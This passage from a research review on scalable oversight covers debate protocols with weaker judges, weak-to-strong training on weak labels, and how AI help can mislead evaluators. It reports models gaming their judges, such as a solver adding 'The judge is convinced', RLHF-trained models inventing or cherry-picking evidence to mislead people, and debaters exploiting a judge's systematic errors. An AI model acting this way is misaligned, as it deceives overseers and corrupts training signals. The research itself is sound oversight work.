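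The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster, although seeing a correct solution could have helped the judge find the fault in a wrong one. The judge's choices depended partly on qualities other than correctness, and direct comparison trained the model towards those qualities more efficiently.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge of it

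The critic's reward stopped improving fairly early, which could mean it was bad at either finding errors or getting the judge to accept them. To separate these explanations, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the correct answers to train two versions of the critic. They rewarded one for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, and the other for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending a right solution or attacking a wrong one.

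The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well, including on new problems. It also learned to convince the judge, but slowly. The rewards for the two tasks are not directly comparable, so the size of the difference means little, but the model could clearly recognise errors and had more trouble writing critiques that convinced the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that its initial verdicts may have been too hard to change.

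The judge's task may be another reason. It had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. A solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer, so a judge that accepts the critic's objection may still have to solve the problem itself to be sure. The researchers point out that this is much harder than confirming a single flaw, which is where debate is supposed to help. A judge told to reject any solution with a serious error would have an easier job, but it would sometimes reject right answers.

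### When the critic overwhelms the judge

In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment in which the critics did learn to exploit the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on mathematics, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The solver's accuracy still improved, and by more than that of a solver trained without a critic.

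These results are compatible because the judge doesn't have to be right most of the time to be useful. Suppose the critic has made the judge so cautious that it approves only 20 percent of right solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. A right solution still gets four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group whose experiments on debate are described below, also argues that the judge's signal only needs to be informative on average. But this difference could easily disappear if the critic became a little more persuasive.

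Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the task and the model's starting skill. Wells's team used problems from MATH, an easier collection that their model could mostly solve, and judge, at the start. Kenton's team believe this is why Wells's team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In such a setting, a critic has few real errors to learn from and may do better by exaggerating. Kenton's model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. It was also more capable, and training adjusted all of its parameters.

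The rules of the two debates also differed. Wells's critics could write several times the 150 words that Kenton's team allowed, and in the longer version they spoke last. With Kenton's weakened judge, the solver spoke last. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them kept Kenton's judge reliable. Carro and colleagues, who review both studies, still call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

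### Does the critic need training at all?

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to test debate protocols without changing the models. They found that optimizing the critic added almost nothing. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every combination with a single "yes" or "no", and its probability of "yes" was the score. The samples for one question cost about $500.

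Optimization here means best-of-n sampling from these texts. The solver draws n solutions at random, with replacement, and submits the one with the highest score. If a pool of N solutions is ranked from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N), the chance of submitting the solution ranked k is

(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no solution drawn beats the given one, and the second is the chance that every solution drawn is worse. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2 percent chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18 percent chance when n is 10. The critic chooses in the same way but picks the lowest score. The solver's scores then account for the critic's choices, so the solver favours solutions that still score well after the strongest critiques.

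The 28 questions included programming problems, coloured-grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can check. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy, but choosing the harshest of several critiques gave about the same accuracy as choosing one at random.

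A better critic seems to help only when it can find a counterexample. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped because they named an input on which the program failed. On one problem, even the best critic couldn't find such an input, and choosing harsher critiques made the results worse.

In one of the group's examples of a successful critique, the judge was right to reject a program but accepted the critic's faulty arithmetic. The program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. The judge gave it a 59 percent chance of being right after a weak critique and no chance after a strong one. The strong critique considered a centre joined to two outer points, where the program gives 6, and claimed that the answer should be 4. The correct answer is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one outer point and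 reaching the other takes four more steps on average.

Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Letting the solver think at the same length as the debate did not produce the same gains on the first two tasks, so the benefit did not come from extra text alone. On the Lean proofs, more thinking worked better than debate.

A follow-up analysis in the report's discussion may explain why a harsher critic added so little. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but picking the most damaging critique mostly did not. The extra critiques seem to have helped by cancelling out some of the noise in the judge's scores.

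Kenton's team reached a different conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was either no better than having no critic or worse, and they consider joint training essential. Best-of-n sampling applies much less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, because it can only select from what a model already writes and it treats each question separately. In reinforcement learning, a solver can discover a trick on one problem, use it on all the others and gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Gould and colleagues accept this limitation, and say that an optimized critic might become useful once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

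Their critics also could not reason in text hidden from the judge. They would list several flaws, admit that these were not flaws, and only then find a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. Kenton's critics could discard their false starts before the judge saw them.

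## Learning from a weaker model's labels

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by labeling the examples that the stronger model trains on. This reverses knowledge distillation, in which a weak model learns from a strong one. The stronger model makes no arguments to adjust, so the designer can only choose which examples the weaker model labels and which labels to keep.

### A small model supervises a large one

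Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment, in which a small model plays the part of a person supervising a superhuman system. It has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. It then labels new examples.
2. A large model, the student, trains on those labels, including the wrong ones.
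3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

If the student does better than its supervisor, the researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it with the performance gap recovered, using the supervisor's own score as the baseline. In one experiment, an old image classifier, AlexNet, identified 56.6 percent of pictures correctly. A stronger model trained on its labels reached 64.2 percent, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9 percent. The gap recovered is

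(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 0.42.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
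| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies, without the preferences |

The last task had the worst results, and it is the closest to how developers train assistants, because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a model that predicts people's preferences.

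In chess, a larger student recovered less of the gap under the same supervisor. Training two intermediate models, each on the labels of the one before, reduced this problem. This isn't a general solution, though, because it helped only slightly with the language questions in early tests and not at all with preferences.

### When the student copies mistakes

Burns and colleagues think a student can surpass its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to show it which of its abilities to use.

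How much the student copies the supervisor's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule predicts them, so the student still fits the labels best by answering correctly. If the supervisor mislabels the 200 longest statements, the student can fit the labels better by learning to reverse its answer whenever a statement is long.

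The researchers tested this with artificial labels that were wrong as often as a weak model's but on different examples. The students' results varied widely. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In a more extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the weak model's label, so the student could reproduce the labels by copying. The share of the gap that the student recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent.

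Real weak labels fall between these extremes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the examples. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percent of the performance gap. Finding that moment requires correct labels, as it did for the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic.

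Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. To strengthen this tendency, the researchers changed the training target to

(1 − α)w + αs,

where w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and s is 1 if the student itself leans towards yes and 0 otherwise. For the largest students, the weight α rose to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 but the student leans towards yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8. Training then strengthens the student's answer instead of the supervisor's.

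This raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. It made smaller students slightly worse, presumably because they were less often right when they disagreed with the supervisor. The method also requires a rough estimate of how many answers should be yes, which makes it hard to use outside simple classification.

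In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove that the student's gain over its supervisor is roughly equal to the misfit, meaning how much the trained student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit and gains nothing. The result depends on assumptions about what the student can learn, since a student that failed to learn from good labels would also disagree with them.

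### Clean labels on easy problems

If a supervisor makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, the designer could have it label only easy ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained this way can still answer hard questions. They sorted questions from four datasets by human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They trained a model on high-school science and mathematics questions and tested it on college ones. They also trained a model on word problems with two or three steps and tested it on problems with six to eleven.

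Their measure is

(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is a score on hard questions, after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, or with no training. If the scores are 58, 60 and 50 percent, easy training delivers 80 percent of the benefit of hard training. In the experiments, the figure was usually between 70 and 100 percent. Some of this "training" consisted only of putting about ten solved examples in the prompt.

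These hard questions had clean labels, which a real developer might not have. Hase and colleagues note that even people who have a PhD or are studying for one can get up to 40 percent of some specialised physics problems wrong. When the labels on hard questions were noisier or cost more to collect, training on easy questions could give better results on the hard ones. They also found signs that the benefit shrinks when the difference in difficulty is large enough.

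In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator to score solution steps on the three easiest levels of the MATH competition problems, then used it to score solutions to the two hardest levels. A model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5 percent on a 500-problem test when the evaluator picked the best of 1,024 attempts. A smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning on the evaluator's scores, reached 34.0 percent. Newer models can solve most MATH problems, so the scores are dated, but the experiment shows that some skill at checking solutions carries over from easy problems to harder ones.

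Burns and colleagues had less success with chess. Models trained on correct answers to easy puzzles improved on average, and often on somewhat harder puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge a model already has, however hard the question is. This would explain the limit in chess if the models didn't already know how to solve the hardest puzzles, because a student that still has to learn the hard material needs examples that contain some of it.

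### Examples with an easy clue and a hard one

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a supervisor can provide such examples without understanding the hard part. They imagine pictures of dogs in which the face is an easy clue and the tail a hard one. Some pictures show only the face, some only the tail and some both.

Their weak model adds up the evidence in a picture using one set of weights. It can't learn the hard clue, which comes in two opposite forms with the same meaning. Suppose a dog's tail can appear as a bright streak or a dark one. If the model counts bright streaks as evidence for a dog, it has to count dark ones as evidence against. It therefore does no better than chance on pictures that show only a tail. The strong model can learn a separate detector for each form.

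In one simulation, 40 percent of the examples had only the easy clue, 30 percent had only the hard clue and 30 percent had both. With 1,000 examples in these proportions, an ideal weak model would give these labels:

| Clues in the example | Examples | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Easy and hard | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Hard only | 300 | 150 | 150 |

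The weak model is right 85 percent of the time, close to the 85.1 percent in the simulation. The hard clue appears in 600 examples, 450 with the right label and 150 with the wrong one. Because right labels outnumber wrong ones three to one, the student can learn what the clue means. Without the mixed examples, the labels would split 150 to 150, and the student could learn nothing about the clue from them.

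So the weak model's labels are most useful on mixed examples, not on those with only an easy clue. This doesn't contradict the results on easy questions, because the students in those experiments had already learned a great deal in pretraining, while Oh and colleagues start with an untrained student.

The amount of data matters too. With 75 examples, the simulated student memorised its training set and did about as well on new examples as its supervisor. With 2,000, it surpassed the supervisor. With 20,000, it was almost perfect early in training but then got worse. Once a student fits the correct labels, it learns little more from them and learns mostly from the wrong ones.

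A test on real images gave weaker support. The researchers paired handwritten digits, some dimmed to near invisibility, and trained models to tell odd pairs from even ones. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 training images, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. These differences follow the predicted pattern, but most are small compared with the variation between the five runs.

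Oh and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately select mixed examples, but they don't say how to recognise them. Recognising one is difficult if no supervisor can see the hard clue.

### Keeping only the labels worth trusting

Another approach is to let the supervisor label everything and then discard the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the weak model was most confident in. This helped when about 60 percent of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80 percent were.

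Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use the weak model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence to judge its labels. They train a small network on questions with known answers. The network takes the numbers in the weak model's last layer after the model has answered, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It then scores the weak model's labels on a different set of questions, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

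The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five of their experiments. Within each row, every trained student had the same number of examples.

| Task and models | Supervisor | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
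| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels did better than random ones in every row, and in four of the five they came within a point of correct labels or beat them. The gain over random ones was largest for OLMo2 on general knowledge, where random weak labels had hardly improved the student. With OLMo2 in chess, even trusted labels left the student 13 points below the one trained on correct moves.

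Some students improved a lot even with very weak supervisors. The Qwen chess supervisor found the right move only 6.9 percent of the time, yet a student trained on a random selection of its moves reached 38.1 percent. The student scored zero before training, so it probably learned from the labels mainly what kind of answer to give.

This is why Uzunoğlu and colleagues, like Hase and colleagues, measure recovery from the untrained student's score. With the supervisor's score as the baseline, the untrained Qwen student in the first row would already have recovered

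(79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78

of the gap, without seeing a single label. A student can surpass its supervisor simply because it was better to begin with. In some of Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, training on a much weaker model's labels even left the student worse than it had been without training.

The trust function tended to choose easier chess puzzles. To see whether this explained its success, the researchers trained other students on puzzles of the same difficulty but with ordinary weak labels.

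| Training puzzles and labels | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Easier puzzles, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Trusted puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trusted puzzles, correct labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

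Easier puzzles alone helped the two smaller students but slightly hurt the two larger ones. For the largest student, the trusted puzzles were better than random ones even when both had correct labels, so the trust function did more than remove errors. It may have selected puzzles that are good for learning for reasons other than being easy. Easier puzzles may also work well only when their labels are correct, which the researchers did not test.

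When each trained student supervised the next larger one, the 14B model at the end of the chain reached 48.2 percent in chess, compared with 44.1 percent when it learned directly from the smallest model. Without trust filtering, the chain improved the result by only one point.

The method needs correct answers to similar questions. A trust function trained on one multiple-choice test worked on others, but became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess.

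Keeping only trusted labels could also discard the examples that teach a student the most, so Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) keep some of the doubtful ones in *DC-W2S*. They train a model to judge the steps in arguments about biology, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic judges label each step. The researchers then sort the steps into four groups by whether the judges agree on the step itself and whether they tend to agree on the 20 most similar steps. They draw training examples as equally as possible from the four groups, because they find that training mostly on unanimous steps or mostly on disputed ones gives worse results. They report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps. Most of their judges see the correct final answer, though, so this method also needs an answer key.

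### An accurate supervisor can be the wrong choice

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that choosing the most accurate supervisor can be a mistake, because a student inherits only the errors it can learn.

Their theory covers students that respond to labels in a linear way, such as a simple predictor trained on top of a frozen model. In the main case, the supervisor's error has two parts, one that the student can reproduce and one that it can't. The student's average squared error is

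A + L,

where A is the error it would have even with perfect labels and L is the part of the supervisor's error that it can learn.

Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures fit a supervisor whose error has one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and a student for which A is 2. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, lower than its supervisor's, if it can learn only the small part, and 2 + 4 = 6, higher than its supervisor's, if it can learn only the large part.

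In simulations, the researchers ranked supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. The researchers built these sets of supervisors themselves, so the results show that the rankings can differ but not how often they do. They didn't test language models, and ordinary training of a large model isn't linear.

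Still, Burns and colleagues found something similar in language models, where labels with the same accuracy but different error patterns produced very different students. A developer comparing two supervisors should therefore train a student on each one's labels and test both students on some correct labels. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't replace this test. In one of their examples, a developer without correct labels couldn't tell two situations apart, but learning from a given supervisor raises the error by 1 in one and lowers it by 3 in the other. The number of correct labels needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student.

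### Debate as help for the supervisor

The designer can also improve the labels before the student sees them. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li have copies of the strong model debate each example and give the arguments to the weak model as extra context. The weak model learns to label with this help, and the strong model then trains on its labels. Lang and colleagues also combine several weak models, which made better use of long arguments than a single weak model. They report that the combined method improved results on language tasks like those of Burns and colleagues.

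This approach has a risk that ordinary weak labels don't. If the debaters persuade the supervisor of something false, the error comes from the strong model's own arguments. The student may be able to predict such errors easily, and it is most likely to copy errors it can predict.

### When the supervisor is a person

Burns and colleagues object to their own experiments on the grounds that people's errors may be harder for a student to overcome than a small model's. Their students had not been trained to predict a smaller model's errors, and the larger students copied fewer of them. But language models learn to predict what people will say from an enormous amount of human writing. If people approve a flawed proof because it sounds authoritative, a strong student could learn to predict their approval instead of checking the proof. The test that included the supervisor's verdict in every question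 shows how little a student may gain when imitation is that easy.

The benchmarks may also be too easy because the pretraining text, which people wrote, probably contains answers to many of the test questions, at least indirectly. The weak labels then only have to bring out something the student was already trained on. Knowledge that no person has would not be in that text and might be harder to bring out.

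The image experiment partly addresses this second concern. The stronger image models had learned from unlabeled pictures, yet they recovered 42 and 58 percent of the gap. But their supervisor was a small neural network, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with human errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest available models, which would test both concerns more directly.

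Trust functions would be difficult to use with human supervisors, because they rely on a model's internal activity. A developer would instead have to use signals such as people's stated confidence or their agreement with each other. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected a weak model's labels by its confidence, or by its agreement with a second model, the students usually did worse than with the trust function. Agreement is also least informative where people tend to make the same mistakes, which are the ones a student can most easily learn.

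## When guidance misleads the evaluator or replaces its judgment

When a person is the judge, help from a stronger AI system can do harm in three ways. Suppose an AI system advises a hospital pharmacist who approves changes to prescriptions. The system might persuade her that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe. It might give her correct advice for a year while she loses the ability to spot such combinations without it. Or it might learn that she approves almost anything at the end of a shift and send its requests then. Even if those changes were all safe, her approval would no longer depend on the reasons for them.

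An honest adviser would avoid misleading the evaluator but could still replace its judgment. Researchers have looked for these two harms mostly in separate experiments, with different kinds of help.

### Does it work as well for a falsehood?

One way to test guidance is to ask whether it works as well for a false claim as for a true one. Let a be the share of true claims that judges accept and b the share of false ones, with the same system arguing for both. If a − b is zero, the system can win approval for anything equally easily. When a consultant argues for the true answer half the time,

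a − b = 2 × accuracy − 1.

In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges heard a consultant who could quote from a story the judges could not see. The judges were right 78 percent of the time, accepting true claims 56 percentage points more often than false ones. In Carro and colleagues' study, 48.75 percent of people given a consultant on unfamiliar science chose correctly. If the consultants argued for true and false claims equally often, these people accepted false claims slightly more often than true ones.

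The test also helps with the third harm, manipulation, which philosophers define in different ways. On the simplest account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as the end-of-shift trick does. This leaves out misleading statistics, which work through reasoning but which most people would also call manipulative. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. On this account, it is manipulative to frighten people about an invented danger but not about a real one.

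Moti Gorin argued in 2014 that a manipulator can also use good reasons, as long as the manipulator doesn't choose them because they are good. A politician might quote a true statistic only because it did well with a focus group, and would have quoted a false one if it had done better. A model trained only on a judge's approval is similar, though it need not intend anything. Training reinforces whatever wins approval, so the model learns to give sound reasons only to the extent that the judge approves of them.

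A good score on the test can be misleading if the system is bad at arguing for falsehoods. In an earlier study by Carro and others, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models trained to be honest argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. The same judge might do much worse against a system with more practice at deception, such as a sneaky prover. The test also can't measure dependence, which appears only when the help stops.

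### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Training on human feedback can make a model's false claims more convincing even if nobody asks it to deceive. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a model with a standard procedure on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer from the model before or after training was right, and compared these judgments with the known answers.

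Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. When the trained models were wrong about a story, they tended to invent or cherry-pick evidence and build a consistent case. Their faulty programs more often passed the simple tests people ran. People given an hour instead of ten minutes would presumably have caught more of these errors, but a developer who needs thousands of judgments can't allow an hour for each.

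Wen's team also tried a probe, a small classifier of a model's internal activity, as a safeguard. Probes had previously detected models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden cue appeared. Wen's probe did not reliably detect unintended sophistry, perhaps because no single hidden cue separates a convincing wrong answer from an honest mistake.

Later work has found the same problem with AI judges. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the solver learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Such remarks fit right and wrong answers equally well, so they fail the test. A critic slowed the exploitation, but these runs don't show how quickly a model would learn to fool people, or whether a critic would protect them.

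### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a debate can correct people who begin with a false belief, at least temporarily. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Across their experiments they collected 507 decisions from human judges. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a wrong one. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also think American policy in the 1970s dealt only with research on them.

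Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and had no information about what the judge believed.

| Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate, which is a problem if their verdicts are used to train a model.

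Debate seems to have corrected many wrong beliefs without making the judges reliable. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few people, 57.6 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. The comparison with the consultancy group is also uncertain, because that group started ten points higher and had less room to improve, and the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance.

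The related question tested whether the correction had spread to the rest of the topic. For example, after a debate about policy in the 1970s, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues believe the benefit carries over, because judges did about as well on related questions as on the original ones. But 58.4 percent was not significantly better than chance (95 percent interval, 49 to 67). The researchers also asked the related question right after the debate, so the study doesn't show whether the correction lasts.

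Strongly held beliefs may be harder to correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and had them assess 121 difficult claims. Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points, with weaker statistical support, for the sceptics, who most needed correcting. Probably few of Carro's judges felt strongly about supersonic aircraft, which may be why their wrong beliefs were easier to correct.

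### When the judge is a weaker model

When Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before AI judges, the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 percent before the debate to 47.5 percent afterwards, about the level of guessing. Larger models' accuracy fell less or rose slightly. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models' training data already contained most of the facts, so a debate could add little.

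The researchers instructed some models to hold a correct or a wrong general belief to imitate human judges with prior beliefs. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Assigned belief | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| Wrong | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

Debate moved each group further towards its initial belief, as if the judge had picked out the arguments that supported it. A consultant moved both groups' accuracy towards 50 percent, as expected if the judge sometimes deferred to both right and wrong consultants. Other models responded better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, and its accuracy when its initial belief was wrong rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

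However, being told to hold a belief is different from holding it. The prompt included instructions to answer from an assigned point of view and to change that view if the debate gave good enough reasons. Some models may simply have given the first instruction more weight.

### Errors that a whole jury shares

In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues set out to test, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Suppose a judge is right about 95 percent of small claims but always misjudges one kind of statistical argument. If the debaters can choose which part of an argument to dispute, the dishonest one can steer every debate towards that kind. The judge's average accuracy is then a poor guide to whether it will decide these debates correctly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post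 from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes systematic human error as a weak point in the institute's safety case for debate.

Voudouris and his co-authors suggest using juries whose members make different mistakes. Voting produced the highest accuracy among Carro's human judges, but it added only one to four percentage points. After a debate, a simple majority was right 62.5 percent of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for individual judges in the same data. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

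Keeping only the confident verdicts helped more. Judges who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 percent left little more than a quarter of the verdicts and barely improved accuracy. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, but this probably works only after a debate, because consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

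AI juries have mostly disappointed, because their members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the usual formula for correlated votes gives 80.5 percent, so the two extra judges add only half a percentage point.

Correlations that high are realistic. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 in juries from one model family and above 0.94 in juries from another. Mixing families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

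*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident and wrong. In 82 of them, a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, which would also make every judge look wrong at once, but a developer without a key cannot tell such errors from mistakes the judges share.

Diversity helped in one of Carro's experiments. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, but it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent when the panel contained several different models. The mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so either the mix of models or the personalities could explain the gain.

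Requiring agreement did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 92.6 to 81.9 percent in panels of three where the majority held the correct belief. Members in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right, and in panels of identical models, those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. A designer who wants a jury should therefore count the votes before the members talk, and use questions with known answers to measure how often members get the same questions wrong.

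### Persuasion by volume

Carro's debaters had to keep each turn under 100 words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are without such a limit. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

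Compared with the control group, ordinary people recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points. AI systems raised it by about 13 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. None of the 275 people had an estimated effect above the AI average.

The researchers then tried two ways of closing the gap. First, they coached the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but were not significantly more persuasive. Second, they made the AI write about as little and as slowly as a debater. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's advantage over the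 coached debaters disappeared.

The limit reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was false.

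Policy proposals have no right answers, so a − b can't be calculated for opinions about them. But the claims behind those opinions can be checked, and people seem to have given false claims as much weight as true ones. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not test the effect directly by replacing the true claims in a conversation with false ones.

Whether this counts as bypassing people's reasons depends on why volume persuades. Each extra claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases people are responding to reasons, though sometimes false ones. Or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. Hackenburg and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They expected that if the AI's long, fast messages had kept people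 from thinking of objections, its effect would fade faster than the human persuaders'. It didn't fade faster. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

The limit on speed and length was the only safeguard that worked in these experiments, and it is easy to apply. But it only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to about that of a very good debater, and it removed true claims along with false ones. Kenton and colleagues accepted the same trade-off when they limited the length of critiques.

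### Help that leaves people worse off alone

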